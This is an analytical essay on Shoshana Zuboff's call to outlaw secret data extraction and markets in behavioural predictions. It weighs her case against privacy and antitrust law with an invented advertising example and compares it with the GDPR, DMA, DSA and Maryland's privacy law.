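# Shoshana Zuboff's proposal to outlaw secret data extraction and markets in human futures

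## What does Zuboff want to outlaw?

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that democracies should outlaw two common practices of the internet economy: taking data about people's lives without their knowledge, and selling predictions of what people will do. She is best known for *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), a book about how Google, then Facebook, then much of the rest of the economy came to earn money this way.

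"Surveillance capitalism" is Zuboff's own term for an economic order in which companies take private human experience as free raw material, turn it into data and sell predictions made from the data. She distinguishes it from digital technology itself, which she thinks it has hijacked. Her proposed bans would therefore apply to a way of making money, and search engines and phones could stay.

### The business she describes

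*It's not that we've failed to rein in Facebook and Google* (Zuboff, 2019), an article for The Guardian, gives the most compact statement of both the problem and the remedy. In Zuboff's account, the business starts when a company records something a person does, often something the person would never think of as a record, such as a walk in the park, the hunt for a parking space or a voice at the breakfast table. Secret extraction means taking data about people without their knowledge or any real chance to refuse. In a New York Times essay six months later, Zuboff (2020) cites tests by The Wall Street Journal in which Facebook received heart rates from a pulse-measuring app and menstrual cycles from a period tracker without the users' knowledge.

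Companies use some of the data to improve the service. A search engine company, for example, can use data on which results people click to rank results better for its users. Zuboff calls the rest behavioural surplus, meaning data about people's behaviour beyond what the company needs to run or improve the service they are using. Surplus can come from things people shared willingly. Someone who posts a photo probably doesn't know that its colour saturation, or the exclamation marks in the caption, may help a company predict what they will do next.

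The company then feeds the surplus into machine-learning models to compute prediction products, which are estimates of what a person will do, such as the chance of clicking on an advertisement. (Lawyers, especially in Europe, use "profiling" for any automated use of personal data to assess or predict someone's traits or behaviour.) Zuboff describes one such product, Facebook's "loyalty prediction", which identified customers "at risk" of switching brands so that advertisers could reach them before they switched.

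Finally, the company sells its predictions to other businesses in what Zuboff calls markets in human futures, or behavioural futures markets. In a commentary for Harvard's Carr Center, Zuboff compares the trade to selling wheat by the ton or oil by the barrel. The people whose behaviour is being predicted are not party to the trade. The Intercept (2019), introducing an interview with Zuboff, explained that she finds the familiar slogan about free online services, "you are the product", too weak, because she sees users as an input and the prediction as the product.

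### A worked example

Zuboff's main example is online advertising. A small calculation, using invented numbers, shows why advertising rewards collecting data.

A shoe shop offers a news site $1.50 for each click on its ad and nothing for showing it. Showing the ad once is therefore worth $1.50 multiplied by the chance of a click, which is 3 cents at a 2% chance and 4.5 cents at 3%.

Knowing more about readers lets the site tell them apart, though it doesn't make any of them likelier to click. Suppose a garden centre also offers $1.50 a click. If the site knows only that somebody is reading the news, it predicts a 2% chance of a click on either ad, and earns an average of 3 cents whichever it shows. Then it gets its readers' search and location histories, which show that half are runners, with a 3% chance of clicking on shoes and a 1% chance of clicking on plants, and half are gardeners, with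 the chances reversed. The site now shows each reader the better ad and earns an average of 4.5 cents. Over a million showings, it earns $45,000 instead of $30,000 from the same readers and advertisers, at the same price per click.

That extra $15,000 is a small example of what Zuboff calls the surveillance dividend. A rival site that declines to collect the histories doesn't earn it.

The same arithmetic explains Zuboff's more alarming claim, that companies move from predicting behaviour to shaping it. Showing an ad with a 3% chance of a click is worth 4.5 cents, but a certain click would be worth the full $1.50. A company that can raise the chance, say by catching the runner just after a run, will earn more than one that only predicts well. Competition therefore drives firms, in Zuboff's words, to "turn predictions into guarantees". Her favourite offline example is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone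 game whose players walk around hunting imaginary creatures. Restaurants and shops paid the company behind it for "footfall", much as advertisers pay for clicks. The arithmetic shows only that companies have a reason to try to shape behaviour, and how well they succeed is an empirical question.

Zuboff uses two figures to convey the size of the business, and both need some care. She writes that Google's revenues grew by 3,590% from 2000 to 2004, while the company was building its targeted advertising. That growth looks roughly right if measured from 2001, when Google took in about $86 million, to 2004, when it took in about $3.2 billion. The bigger problem is that her New York Times essay says the number "represents" the surveillance dividend, when it covers all of Google's growth, including whatever came from better search and from more people being online. In the invented example, this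 would be like attributing the whole $45,000 to the readers' histories.

The other figure is Facebook's "more than 6 million predictions per second". Zuboff takes it from a confidential company document, leaked in 2018, that describes an internal "prediction engine" fed with trillions of data points a day. Tina Krell, then an associate researcher at a Berlin institute for internet research, heard Zuboff use the same material in a lecture there. In *Packaging and scholarship*, Krell (2020) objected that Zuboff was relying on press reports of two leaked documents, and that other researchers could not check what the reports said because one was behind a paywall and the other did not include the document. Even if the figure is accurate, it counts predictions made rather than predictions sold, and would presumably include guesses about which post a user would like to see first.

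### The two bans

Zuboff wants lawmakers to outlaw "the secret theft of private experience" at the start of this chain and "markets that trade in human futures" at its end.

She made the same case that November at a Fortune magazine conference in Paris. *Harvard Economist Calls for Outlaw of Online Advertising Markets* (Hackett, 2019) reports that she told the audience companies must not take people's experience "without our knowledge, without our consent or right to combat". She said any primary-school class would know the word for it: "Call it theft." She described online advertising as the first globally successful market in human futures, so it is almost certainly the first she would close.

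The two bans would affect the news site differently. A ban on secret extraction would take away the search and location histories it had secretly gathered on its readers. It could still sell advertisements, but it would have to go back to its 2% guess and its 3 cents. Under a ban on human futures markets, the site could not lawfully charge for its prediction, even if its runners had fully agreed to let it know everything about them, so it would lose the 4.5 cents. It is harder to tell whether it would also lose the 3 cents, because the 2% guess is also a prediction of human behaviour, though a crude one.

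Zuboff asks for both bans because, as she told the Paris audience, the law must "interrupt supply and demand". Each ban helps to cover what the other would miss. If lawmakers banned only secret extraction, companies would still compete on the quality of their predictions and would look for a lawful way to get the same data, such as a consent box that few people read. A ban on the markets alone would still let companies watch people in secret for their own purposes or on behalf of a government.

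Both bans would outlaw a practice entirely rather than limit it. Zuboff has since called this approach abolition, in contrast to regulation, which permits a practice under conditions. She also distinguishes the "upstream" economic operations that cause harm from the "downstream" harms that follow, such as disinformation. The bans target the upstream operations.

To make banning a whole market seem less outlandish, Zuboff points to markets that are already illegal. "We already outlaw markets that traffic in slavery or human organs," she writes in The Guardian, and in Paris she added the trade in babies. The comparison is meant to show that a democracy can ban a market rather than regulate it, even when the market is profitable and has eager buyers. She argues that markets in human futures belong in this group because they have, as she said in Paris, "predictable destructive consequences" for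 human autonomy and for democratic society, but the comparison does not prove that they have those effects.

### Two further measures

The Guardian article has two more proposals, which get much less attention than the bans. One is for laws that give an advantage to companies willing to break with surveillance capitalism. Zuboff reasons that people who learn about its hidden practices want protection and alternatives, so a company that offered a decent alternative would be "likely to attract just about every person on Earth" as a customer.

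This seems far too optimistic, and one of her own examples is evidence against it. When Delta Air Lines tried out face recognition at Atlanta airport, 98% of the nearly 25,000 passengers a week opted in, saving an average of two seconds each at boarding. Zuboff would answer that these passengers were making a private choice with public consequences, and could not see the systems that such data feeds. That is a fair reply, but it means competitors cannot count on good behaviour alone to win customers, which may be the best argument for having the law favour companies that behave well.

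She also wants legal support for new forms of collective action, modelled on the labour movement, which about a hundred years ago secured laws protecting trade unions, collective bargaining and strikes. Users of a search engine have no equivalent protections. The idea is attractive, but Zuboff does not say who would bargain with Google on behalf of its users, or what a strike by them would involve. The proposal does fit her objection to giving individuals "ownership" of their data, which she dismisses as an individual solution to a collective problem.

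### What she leaves open

These proposals are principles. Zuboff appears never to have published a draft statute, and her later calls for new law are no more specific. In the abstract of *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, Zuboff (2022) asks for new institutions, new statements of rights, and laws "purpose-built for a democratic digital century". A legislator who agreed with her completely would still have to decide several things without her guidance.

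One unclear point is what counts as secret. Zuboff plainly does not think that a privacy policy is enough to make data extraction open, since she calls such documents "surveillance policies", but she does not say what would be enough. Her wording in Paris suggests that taking data with real knowledge and consent would be lawful. In the Berlin lecture, as Krell reports it, she proposed to outlaw taking human experience and translating it into information, with no mention of secrecy. Read literally, that would be a much broader ban. The report may be only a loose paraphrase of her talk, but a statute would have to specify whether the ban covers only secret extraction.

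It is also unclear what counts as selling a prediction. In the invented auction, the shoe shop buys clicks and never sees the 3% figure. The site keeps the prediction and uses it to choose which ad to show. Zuboff treats the whole arrangement as a sale of predictions, which is reasonable as economics because the prediction makes the slot worth more. But a judge applying a statute against "selling predictions" might well see only a sale of advertising space.

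The scope of the market ban is just as unclear. Krell came away from the lecture "clueless about what exactly she wants to outlaw", partly because of the word "futures". In finance, a futures contract fixes today the price of something to be delivered later. Traders use it to reduce their risk, and it is not supposed to affect what is delivered. Krell guessed that Zuboff meant advertisers buying information about behaviour in order to influence it, and found "futures" a misleading term for that. Many businesses outside advertising also pay for predictions about people. Zuboff says surveillance capitalism has spread into fields including insurance, finance, health and education, but she does not say whether a lender could still buy a credit score.

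Zuboff's next book might settle some of this. She had hoped to publish a book on AI in 2026, but it has not appeared. The London publisher Profile Books has announced an untitled book by her for 18 March 2027. The bookseller Lehmanns lists it for 6 May 2027, and an earlier listing at Blackwell's gave September 2026. Profile says the book will make a case for "new institutions, rights, and laws", but its description does not mention AI, so this may not be the book she had planned for 2026.

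### The 2026 restatement

Her language has become harsher. In the Berlin lecture she said of the new corporate power that "it is not totalitarian power", since it sends nobody to a camp. The English headline of her July 2026 essay in the Spanish newspaper El País calls technology industry leaders "totalitarians-for-profit". ElHuffPost's *Shoshana Zuboff, profesora emérita de Harvard* (2026) quoted the Spanish version of the phrase, "totalitarismo con ánimo de lucro", and linked it to the mass extraction of personal information.

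According to the summary printed above Zuboff's (2026) essay, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, business practices that do unacceptable harm to people "must be abolished. We did it with child labor. And with slavery". The summary attributes a worldwide collapse of democracy to "corporate power brokers" and describes political leaders who improvise from one crisis to the next. The essay itself opens in November 2019, eight days before the Paris talk, when Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the European Commission, came to Berlin to present Zuboff with an award for her book. Zuboff recalls von der Leyen promising that for Europe "new technologies will never mean new values".

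Zuboff's list of precedents already included slavery in 2019. She added child labour later, and it fits her proposed ban on secret data extraction better than organs or babies do. Child labour laws prohibited one way of producing cloth but let factories keep making and selling it. A ban on secret extraction would similarly let websites keep operating but prohibit one way of collecting data. Her ban on human futures markets is more radical because it would outlaw the product itself.

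## Why does she say privacy law, antitrust law and regulation are not enough?

Zuboff's bans are sweeping, so she needs to explain why milder laws would not be enough, and she gives a reason for each of the obvious alternatives. She does not oppose those alternatives. In the Guardian article, she calls privacy and antitrust law "critical" and says only that neither is adequate.

### Privacy law

Her 2019 case against privacy law is really a case against one proposal, that people should own the data about them. It runs roughly like this:

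1. Nobody can own data about their life until somebody has turned their life into data. A law that hands out ownership therefore accepts the taking.
2. The money is in the predictions, and the company would keep those.
3. Owners act one at a time, and the problem is collective.
4. So data ownership would leave surveillance capitalism standing.

She thinks this is why Facebook could afford to invite privacy regulation, as its vice-president Nick Clegg had just done on the BBC.

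The invented news site illustrates her point. It earned an extra 1.5 cents per showing by knowing which readers were runners. If each reader owned their search history and could charge for it, a runner might charge half a cent per showing. The site would still make an extra cent and go on predicting, so ownership would split the surveillance dividend without ending it.

Her point about collective problems is the best of these, though she doesn't explain why. Once enough runners have sold their histories, the site can learn that people who open the weather page at six in the morning tend to click on shoes, and apply that to a runner who refused to sell. Zuboff (2020) comes close to this in the New York Times when she calls it a delusion that "privacy is private". One of her examples is a Microsoft database of 10 million face images, which were taken from the internet without anyone's knowledge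 and helped to build systems for watching other people. Its users included two Chinese suppliers of equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the state keeps Uighurs under constant surveillance.

The ownership argument mostly doesn't apply to privacy law in general. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, a 2020 review of Zuboff's book for the Yale Law Journal, Amy Kapczynski remarks that anyone who reads some legal scholarship soon learns that no one owns data. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, doesn't grant ownership either. It requires a company to have a legal ground before collecting any personal data, and it also covers predictions about identifiable people.

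Zuboff argues more broadly in a 2022 paper in Organization Theory, where she calls privacy a "zombie category" and says most of the discussion concerns damage control after extraction has already become normal. She counts deletion, portability and data minimisation as damage control. This is true of deletion but not of minimisation, because a rule that companies may collect only what they need for a stated purpose restricts the extraction itself. Behavioural surplus is by definition data beyond what the service needs, so a court that enforced minimisation strictly could eliminate much of it. The rule's weakness is that companies write the statement of purpose and can try to include advertising in it.

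She also has some evidence that privacy law falls short in practice. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties studied real-time bidding, the automated auctions in which sites broadcast details about a visitor to potential advertisers. It found that these auctions expose an average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and an average European's 376 times. Zuboff concludes that current law mitigates these operations without abolishing them. That's fair, but the figures don't show whether the law is weak or regulators rarely enforce a strong one, and the law would need replacing only if it is weak.

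She would add "epistemic rights", meaning rights over who gets to know what. In the 2020 essay, Zuboff wants each person to have a legal right to decide whether any part of their life becomes data. This sounds awkwardly like the individual solution she had just rejected. The difference seems to be that she calls the rights inalienable, so people couldn't sell them as they could sell property. But she also builds on a 1967 opinion by the US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas, who described privacy as a person's freedom to choose when to share secrets and with whom. Someone with that freedom could presumably still share them with Google by ticking a consent box. In a 2023 Irish Times interview, *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie*, she argues that individuals can't realistically opt out by themselves and need a "right to sanctuary", meaning that the law should make refusal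 possible for everyone at once. That's a good aim, but it's unclear how the right would differ from better-enforced privacy law.

### Antitrust law

Zuboff argues that when a company's raw material is human behaviour, its size brings social harm and the power to govern as well as economic power. The company governs by setting rules that public institutions would otherwise set. Antitrust law deals only with the economic power, so breaking up Google would not solve the rest of the problem. In her New York Times essay *You Are the Object of a Secret Extraction Operation*, Zuboff (2021) allows that break-ups "may be valuable in some cases" but says they won't affect the underlying operations.

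If a court split the invented news site into ten, each successor would still earn 4.5 cents per showing with the readers' histories and 3 cents without them. Each would still have an incentive to use the histories, because it would fall behind the other nine if it abstained. A firm too small to gather its own data could get it from another company. Real advertising already looks a bit like this. In the figures Zuboff cites, Google sends targeting data to 4,698 firms in the United States and 1,058 in Europe. Newspapers have no monopoly on the internet, yet she also cites a 2017 finding by Princeton researchers that news websites carried more tracking code than sites in any other industry they studied.

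In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, a short book written in reply to Zuboff's, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2020) shares her alarm but thinks she has the cause wrong. He blames monopoly. In a thread reprinted by Boing Boing (2020), he says he doesn't believe that Big Tech used its data to build "a mind-control ray". He argues that if the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people believe them because it is dominant. Monopoly also corrupts politics, because four or five rich companies can easily agree on the policy they want and pay for it. His remedy is antimonopoly enforcement.

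Doctorow hasn't changed his mind. Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, reports a talk at Harvard on 30 September in which he again called for action against tech monopolies. He now says that a platform attracts users with promises, such as respecting their privacy, then betrays them to its business customers, and finally betrays those customers too.

Google's history is evidence against the view that monopoly is the root cause of surveillance, because Google's surveillance began before it had market power. In Zuboff's account, Google began mining its search logs for advertising predictions in 2000 and 2001 because it was a small, weak company whose investors were threatening to leave.

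Facebook's history gives Doctorow more support. In On the Media's *Who Owns the Future?*, a radio programme about an antitrust suit against the company, Dina Srinivasan says that Facebook "flipped that switch" on expanded tracking in June 2014, the same month that Google left the social media market. The timing alone proves little, but competition could plausibly restrain tracking, since users who object to it can leave for a rival. However, users can only leave over tracking they know about, so competition might well restrain visible tracking without limiting the secret extraction that Zuboff wants to ban.

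I haven't found a direct reply from Zuboff to Doctorow.

In her 2022 paper, Zuboff answers anyone who relies "strictly" on economic concentration, and her answer fits him. She writes that there is "more to consider" because oligopoly in this business shades into oligarchy.

But her main example of that supports Doctorow's argument fairly well. Early in the pandemic, Apple and Google refused to adapt their phone operating systems to the contact-tracing apps that several European governments wanted. One European official told Zuboff that Apple could refuse to negotiate because it was the sole gatekeeper of its system. Apple would have had that power even if it had never sold predictions. A more competitive phone market might have helped the health ministries, but a ban on secret extraction wouldn't have.

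The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, said of the two diagnoses, "I think it's both." That seems right. Breaking up the companies wouldn't stop secret extraction, but Zuboff hasn't shown that antitrust is the wrong tool against companies that can defy governments. A legislature might even have to use antitrust to weaken them before it could pass her bans, since by her own figures the four biggest technology companies and their allied groups spent $35.3 million on lobbying in the first half of 2022.

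### Was there no law?

Zuboff also describes how the United States came to have so little law in this area. In June 1997 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and antitrust agency, held hearings on privacy. Technology executives said they could regulate themselves, civil libertarians warned of an unprecedented threat to freedom, and a commissioner asked where to draw the line. The Clinton administration answered that year with a framework for electronic commerce, which had as its first principle "The private sector should lead" and left even privacy largely to the companies.

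By 2000 a majority of the Federal Trade Commission's members had decided that self-regulation wasn't enough, and they proposed basic federal privacy protections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress "lost interest" in regulating how private companies used information, according to Peter Swire, who had been Clinton's chief counsellor for privacy. The intelligence agencies wanted the data. Zuboff describes a 2013 conference at which the CIA's chief technology officer, Gus Hunt, said the agency tried to "collect everything and hang on to it forever".

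Zuboff writes that the FTC's proposal in 2000 would have set the world "on a different path". If so, an ordinary privacy statute would have been enough had it come early enough, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that regulation can't work. She can still argue that the business is now too entrenched for such a statute, which is a weaker but more believable claim.

Kapczynski disputes Zuboff's view that surveillance capitalism operates without law. In the journal New Labor Forum, Zuboff (2019) wrote that the new capitalism is as "untamed by law" as that of the Gilded Age, and her book treats lawlessness as a critical reason for its success. Kapczynski replies that Google and Facebook depend on law for their power. Trade secrecy law helps them hide their data and algorithms, contract law backs their terms of service, and immunities protect them from liability for what users post. Companies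 also try to keep voters from taking these advantages away, for example by claiming that their data is property the government can't take, or that selling it is protected speech.

If Kapczynski is right, lawmakers need to repeal some laws as well as ban some practices. Trade secrecy law would be an obvious place to start, since it helps companies hide what data they take and what they infer from it.

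Here too, Zuboff's work offers only an indirect reply. The 2022 paper draws on the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who found that all three branches of the US government had shaped the law to suit internet companies. Zuboff therefore accepts that lawmakers made choices, but she also calls the absence of law "the keystone" of surveillance capitalism's existence, and the choices she describes are mostly decisions not to intervene. I think Kapczynski has the stronger argument, because a company that can sue to protect its secrets is using the law rather than escaping it.

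Zuboff has changed her position on Apple. Kapczynski was dismayed that the book's ideal seemed to be a world run by firms like Apple instead of firms like Google. In her 2022 paper, Zuboff names Apple as one of the five "surveillance capitalist giants".

### The case against regulation

The 2022 paper makes her fullest case for abolition:

1. Harms such as disinformation are late effects of secret extraction.
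2. Secret extraction is "innately catastrophic" for democracy, so no conditions could make it acceptable.
3. Regulation permits a practice under conditions.
4. So only abolition can end the harms.

To support the claim about late effects, Zuboff divides the history of surveillance capitalism into four stages. In each, companies do something new for money, gain control over something they didn't control before, and cause a new kind of social harm. Each stage makes the next possible.

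| Stage | What companies do | What they come to control | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commodification of human behaviour | Extract data in secret on a massive scale | Who knows what about a person | Loss of privacy, and "epistemic chaos" as corrupt information spreads |
| 2. Concentration of computational knowledge | Gather data, computing power and expertise in a few hands | The production and use of knowledge | Companies know far more about people than people know about them |
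| 3. Remote behavioural actuation | Use what they know to steer behaviour | Individual and collective behaviour | An artificial picture of reality |
| 4. Systemic dominance | Exploit their control of digital infrastructure | Decisions that belong to governments | People trust the companies' systems in place of society |

Zuboff's most developed example is disinformation. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory by treating the meaning of a message as irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending it. Zuboff argues that Facebook, for commercial reasons, was just as indifferent to the meaning of human conversation. Filtering for truth would reduce the flow of posts and clicks from which it extracts data, and she cites research showing that misinformation gets more engagement than reliable news. Moderators and fact-checkers then act after the damage is done. IAPP's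 *Piecemeal approach to regulating Big Tech surveillance threatens democracy* reports her complaint that reformers work separately on privacy, disinformation and democracy, and so miss their common source.

The story is plausible, but it doesn't show that only abolition would help. Without its readers' histories, the invented news site still earns 3 cents per showing, so a false headline that doubles its traffic still doubles its income. Abolition would cut what the site earns per showing by a third and make it harder to aim particular lies at particular people. Those are real gains, but they fall well short of her promise that abolition "eliminates the structural causes of epistemic chaos". A downstream rule, such as one against ranking posts by engagement, might also do some good by itself.

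Her broader evidence is weaker. She notes that the share of the world's population living in autocracies rose from 48% to 68% between 2010 and 2020, as Facebook became a global medium, and she calls disinformation on social media a key mechanism. But many other events in that decade could also have contributed to the rise.

The rest of the argument depends on the word "catastrophic". Anyone who accepts that secret extraction is like slavery will want to outlaw it rather than regulate it. Child labour, her other precedent, supports her case less well. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 kept children under nine out of most textile mills but only limited the hours of older ones, and most countries still let teenagers work under conditions. In November 2021 Zuboff also compared the technology giants to the fossil fuel industry, whose harm depends on how much fuel people burn. She calls her target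 "secret massive-scale extraction", which suggests that the amount of extraction matters too, and if it does, limits could achieve something.

Zuboff ends the paper by comparing secret extraction to the immortal head of the Hydra, a monster that kept growing new heads until Hercules cut that one off with a golden sword. Abolishing secret extraction is her sword. She almost drops the ban on human futures markets. In 2019 she wanted the law to attack both the supply of data and the markets that create demand for it, but here she expects the markets to lose their financial incentive once the secret supply stops. This leaves a gap, because a company could still get the same data through a consent box.

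### From "outlaw" to "abolish"

Her language changed gradually. In 2019 she wanted to "outlaw" the two practices, but she presented this as part of the next "great regulatory vision". By January 2021 she put the choice more starkly, writing in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About* that readers could have democracy or a surveillance society but not both (Zuboff, 2021). That essay also described an "epistemic coup" in four stages, an early version of the scheme in the 2022 paper.

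In her November 2021 essay, Zuboff says that society must outlaw the economic causes of the harms, but a few paragraphs later she says that "regulating extraction" would eliminate the surveillance dividend. A year later, in the paper, she describes a shift "from regulation to abolition". Her proposed ban on extraction had hardly changed, but she now used "regulation" to mean measures that fall short of the remedy, not the remedy itself.

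Zuboff still sees a use for regulation. In 2023 she wanted the EU's new digital laws to be stepping stones, according to The Irish Times, and in a December 2025 interview with El País she called regulation "just a step along the way". This position is easier to defend than her 2022 argument, and closer to how child labour laws developed.

In the same interview she described AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism, "based on theft". She had already described AI in 2020 as the factory that turns people's data into predictions. This account fits chatbots less well. Their developers took huge amounts of text without asking, which is what she means by theft, but much of it was published writing rather than secretly observed behaviour, and a chatbot subscription isn't a prediction of what the subscriber will do. Her two bans would apply if a chatbot company secretly mined conversations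 to target advertisements, but much of chatbot training would fall outside them.

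## How does she judge European and American laws, and how close do they come to her bans?

Zuboff tends to welcome a new European law as a breakthrough but say it isn't nearly enough. She still puts Europe well ahead of the United States. Angwin (2021), in *Understanding the Threat of "Surveillance Capitalism"*, quotes her as placing European leaders "at the head of the queue" in reasserting democratic control over digital life.

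Besides the GDPR, two European laws from 2022 are relevant. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms on illegal content, transparency, audits and some advertising. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets conduct rules for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. The most interesting American law is Maryland's. None of these four laws contains either of her bans in full.

| Law | Secret extraction | Sale of predictions |
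|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Mostly unlawful on paper, with weak enforcement | Lawful, in practice usually with consent |
| DMA | Gatekeepers need consent to combine data across services | Lawful |
| DSA | Not banned, but easier to expose | Platforms may not target ads by profiling children or using sensitive data |
| Maryland's privacy law | Companies may collect only what a requested service needs | Lawful for adults, though selling sensitive data is not |

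### The GDPR

In her 2019 book, Zuboff wrote that the GDPR's effect would depend on how European societies and courts interpreted it, and that popular movements would matter more than the law's wording. She was hopeful. In *resisting surveillance*, a Progressive Post interview before that year's European elections, she said the law had taken Europe "much further ahead" than the previous 20 years, and she wanted new rules to build on it.

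She told ioplus, a Dutch technology news site, that the GDPR was "a good start" but "far from sufficient". She also raised the idea of a model that "redistributes the wealth of data", then added "I don't know". That idea is close to the data ownership she rejects elsewhere. In 2023 she told The Irish Times that the EU had the "best regulation" but that it was "not nearly better enough".

The law allows a company to use personal data on six legal grounds, including a legal duty, a contract with the person, the company's "legitimate interests" and the person's consent. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed. Whichever ground it uses, the company must tell people what it collects and why. The invented news site secretly gathered its readers' search and location histories, so it would already be breaking European law.

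So the GDPR contains a good part of Zuboff's first ban but almost nothing of the second. If the site asks properly for consent and the runners click "accept", the site is allowed to predict their behaviour and earn its 4.5 cents.

Doctorow has a simpler explanation than Zuboff for why so much tracking continues. In *Cosa non ha funzionato con il GDPR* (2026), an extract from his book *Enshittification* published by Il Post, he argues that technology companies break the law openly and get away with it. They pretend that a click on a cookie banner amounts to real consent. He blames the EU's federal structure, which leaves member states much autonomy, including over tax, and he singles out Ireland. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead, and Google, Apple and Meta (Facebook's parent company) all have theirs in Ireland.

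A complaint against Meta shows what he means. The Austrian campaign group noyb filed it on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, saying that Meta was forcing users to accept personalised advertising. In a draft decision, the Irish regulator accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users was a sufficient legal ground. Other European regulators overruled it, but Meta had relied on that argument for more than four and a half years by the time Ireland announced fines of €390 million in January 2023.

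But Meta's next move supports Zuboff's argument. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also rejected Meta's main alternatives to consent, and that November the company began offering Europeans a choice between agreeing to tracking and paying a monthly fee. (Doctorow says the GDPR forbids charging people who refuse, but he overstates this, because the court left room for "an appropriate fee".) Better enforcement would have ended the unlawful tracking sooner, but it would still have left a large market in predictions about people who had clicked "accept".

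### The DMA, Fitbit and Meta

Zuboff had high hopes for the DMA even before the European Commission published its proposals for both laws. On 9 December 2020, days before their publication, she lectured to a European Parliament panel on science and technology. Kritikos (2021), in *Surveillance capitalism and Europe's moral duty to shape a human-centric digital future*, reports that she called the proposals a chance to open the black box of surveillance capitalism. She wanted strong laws on "upstream data extraction practices" and formal recognition of epistemic rights.

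Zuboff also opposed Google's plan to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. Google had offered not to use Fitbit's data for advertising, but according to Digital Policy News' *Europe Urged to Block Google-Fitbit Deal*, she told the panel that approving the purchase on those terms would be a serious mistake. She argued that advertising was only a small part of what such companies did with data, and that health was one of the few areas they hadn't yet fully exploited. She reminded her audience that Facebook had gone back on an earlier assurance to EU regulators about combining its data with WhatsApp's. If officials feared that existing law was too weak to defend a refusal in court, she said, Parliament should hold an emergency session and pass a stronger law, and she named the DMA as the one to use.

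The Commission approved the deal eight days later, with conditions. The main one was a ten-year promise by Google to keep Fitbit users' health data out of its advertising, much the kind of promise Zuboff had warned against. *Google's Fitbit takeover* (2020), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the conditions an improvement on Google's first offer but "insufficient to ensure effective competition".

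The final DMA addresses her WhatsApp example. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. Google would need a user's consent to combine Fitbit records with search histories. All five companies that Zuboff names as surveillance capitalist giants (Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft) are gatekeepers.

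In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this article. It found that Meta had made users choose between tracking and a fee, without offering an equivalent service that used less of their data. In December 2025 Meta agreed to offer EU users such an option, with less personalised ads, from January 2026. This is a gain for users who want to refuse, but those who don't refuse are under the same surveillance as before, and the article doesn't apply to companies too small to be gatekeepers.

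The DMA was not meant to do what Zuboff wanted from it. Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, explained the law's purpose when she shared a stage with Zuboff at Harvard in September 2024. "Just keep the market open," she said, so that people have a choice. Zuboff's objection to antitrust law also applies to this goal, since an open market can be full of companies that sell predictions. Vestager credited Zuboff with giving people the vocabulary to understand the problem. She also summed up European privacy law as "You own your data", an idea Zuboff had dismissed in 2019.

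### The DSA

Zuboff's warmest praise went to the DSA. A few days after EU negotiators agreed on the law in April 2022, she told TIME that it "will make it possible for reality to defeat lies" (Vick, *Europe Is Saving Democracy From Big Tech*).

Her reason was transparency. She said that secrecy had let the companies build their power, and that auditors and researchers could now force open the "black boxes" of data extraction and targeting. She looked forward to data scientists and engineers "working for democracy instead of for the tech companies", with the largest companies paying most of the cost.

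Much of what Zuboff said about the Digital Services Act is right. The Commission can demand access to a very large platform's databases and algorithms, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against Musk's X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers and for a deficient public archive of advertisements. But the platforms hire the firms that audit them each year. Zuboff also said the act eliminates technology companies' "free pass on illegal content", which isn't quite true, because a platform still isn't liable for an illegal post until it knows about it.

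She said little in the interview about the part of the act closest to her programme. Article 26 forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as people's health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 28 forbids them to show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are children. Neither article makes an exception for users who consent. Both are bans of the kind she wants, but they cover only one use of predictions about people.

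They are very small, though. The articles wouldn't cover the invented news site, because they apply to platforms that spread their users' content. If it were a social network, it could still advertise shoes to runners and plants to gardeners. It would have to stop using a guess that someone was pregnant to sell advertisements for prams, but the act wouldn't make it stop collecting the data behind the guess.

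The EU considered going much further. In *Favouring Platforms over Citizens?*, Falkner (2026), a political scientist in Vienna, studied 664 statements about what the DSA should contain, taken from 280 articles in two specialist news services. Whether to prohibit the tracking and profiling of users was among the four most contested questions. Falkner compared the options under debate with the final law and concluded that lawmakers had consistently favoured the platforms' preferences over options that would have done more for citizens' rights. The Commission's first draft had already ruled out some of the stronger options.

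The study measures the DSA against everything that anyone seriously proposed, which is a demanding standard. A law can fall short of the boldest proposal on every point and still be a big improvement, and Falkner accepts that the act is a leap in platform regulation. But the study counts against the view that Europe hadn't thought of a ban, because lawmakers had that option and chose something weaker.

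### "No point regulating"

Zuboff spent most of the same TIME interview praising a new regulation, but at the end she said that the time for regulation was over. She saw "no point regulating something that is fundamentally illegitimate" and thought it should be unlawful instead.

Taken literally, this argument makes the DSA pointless. She had already made it against data ownership in her Progressive Post interview before the 2019 elections, comparing data ownership to arguing about how many hours a seven-year-old should work in a factory. In that comparison, the DSA looks a lot more like a rule about hours than a ban on child labor.

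Zuboff can best reconcile her support for the DSA with her call for abolition by treating the law as a form of inspection. In 2023 she told The Irish Times that governments were "regulating with blinders on" because they couldn't see inside the companies, and that the new laws would send in skilled people "to lift the hood". Factory inspectors are useful to someone who wants to abolish child labour because they find out what is happening and can tell the public. Zuboff makes a similar point in the 2022 paper, writing that the DSA and DMA "create the conditions" for abolishing extraction and redefining it as theft. In December 2025 she described regulation as a step along the way, which fits this reading.

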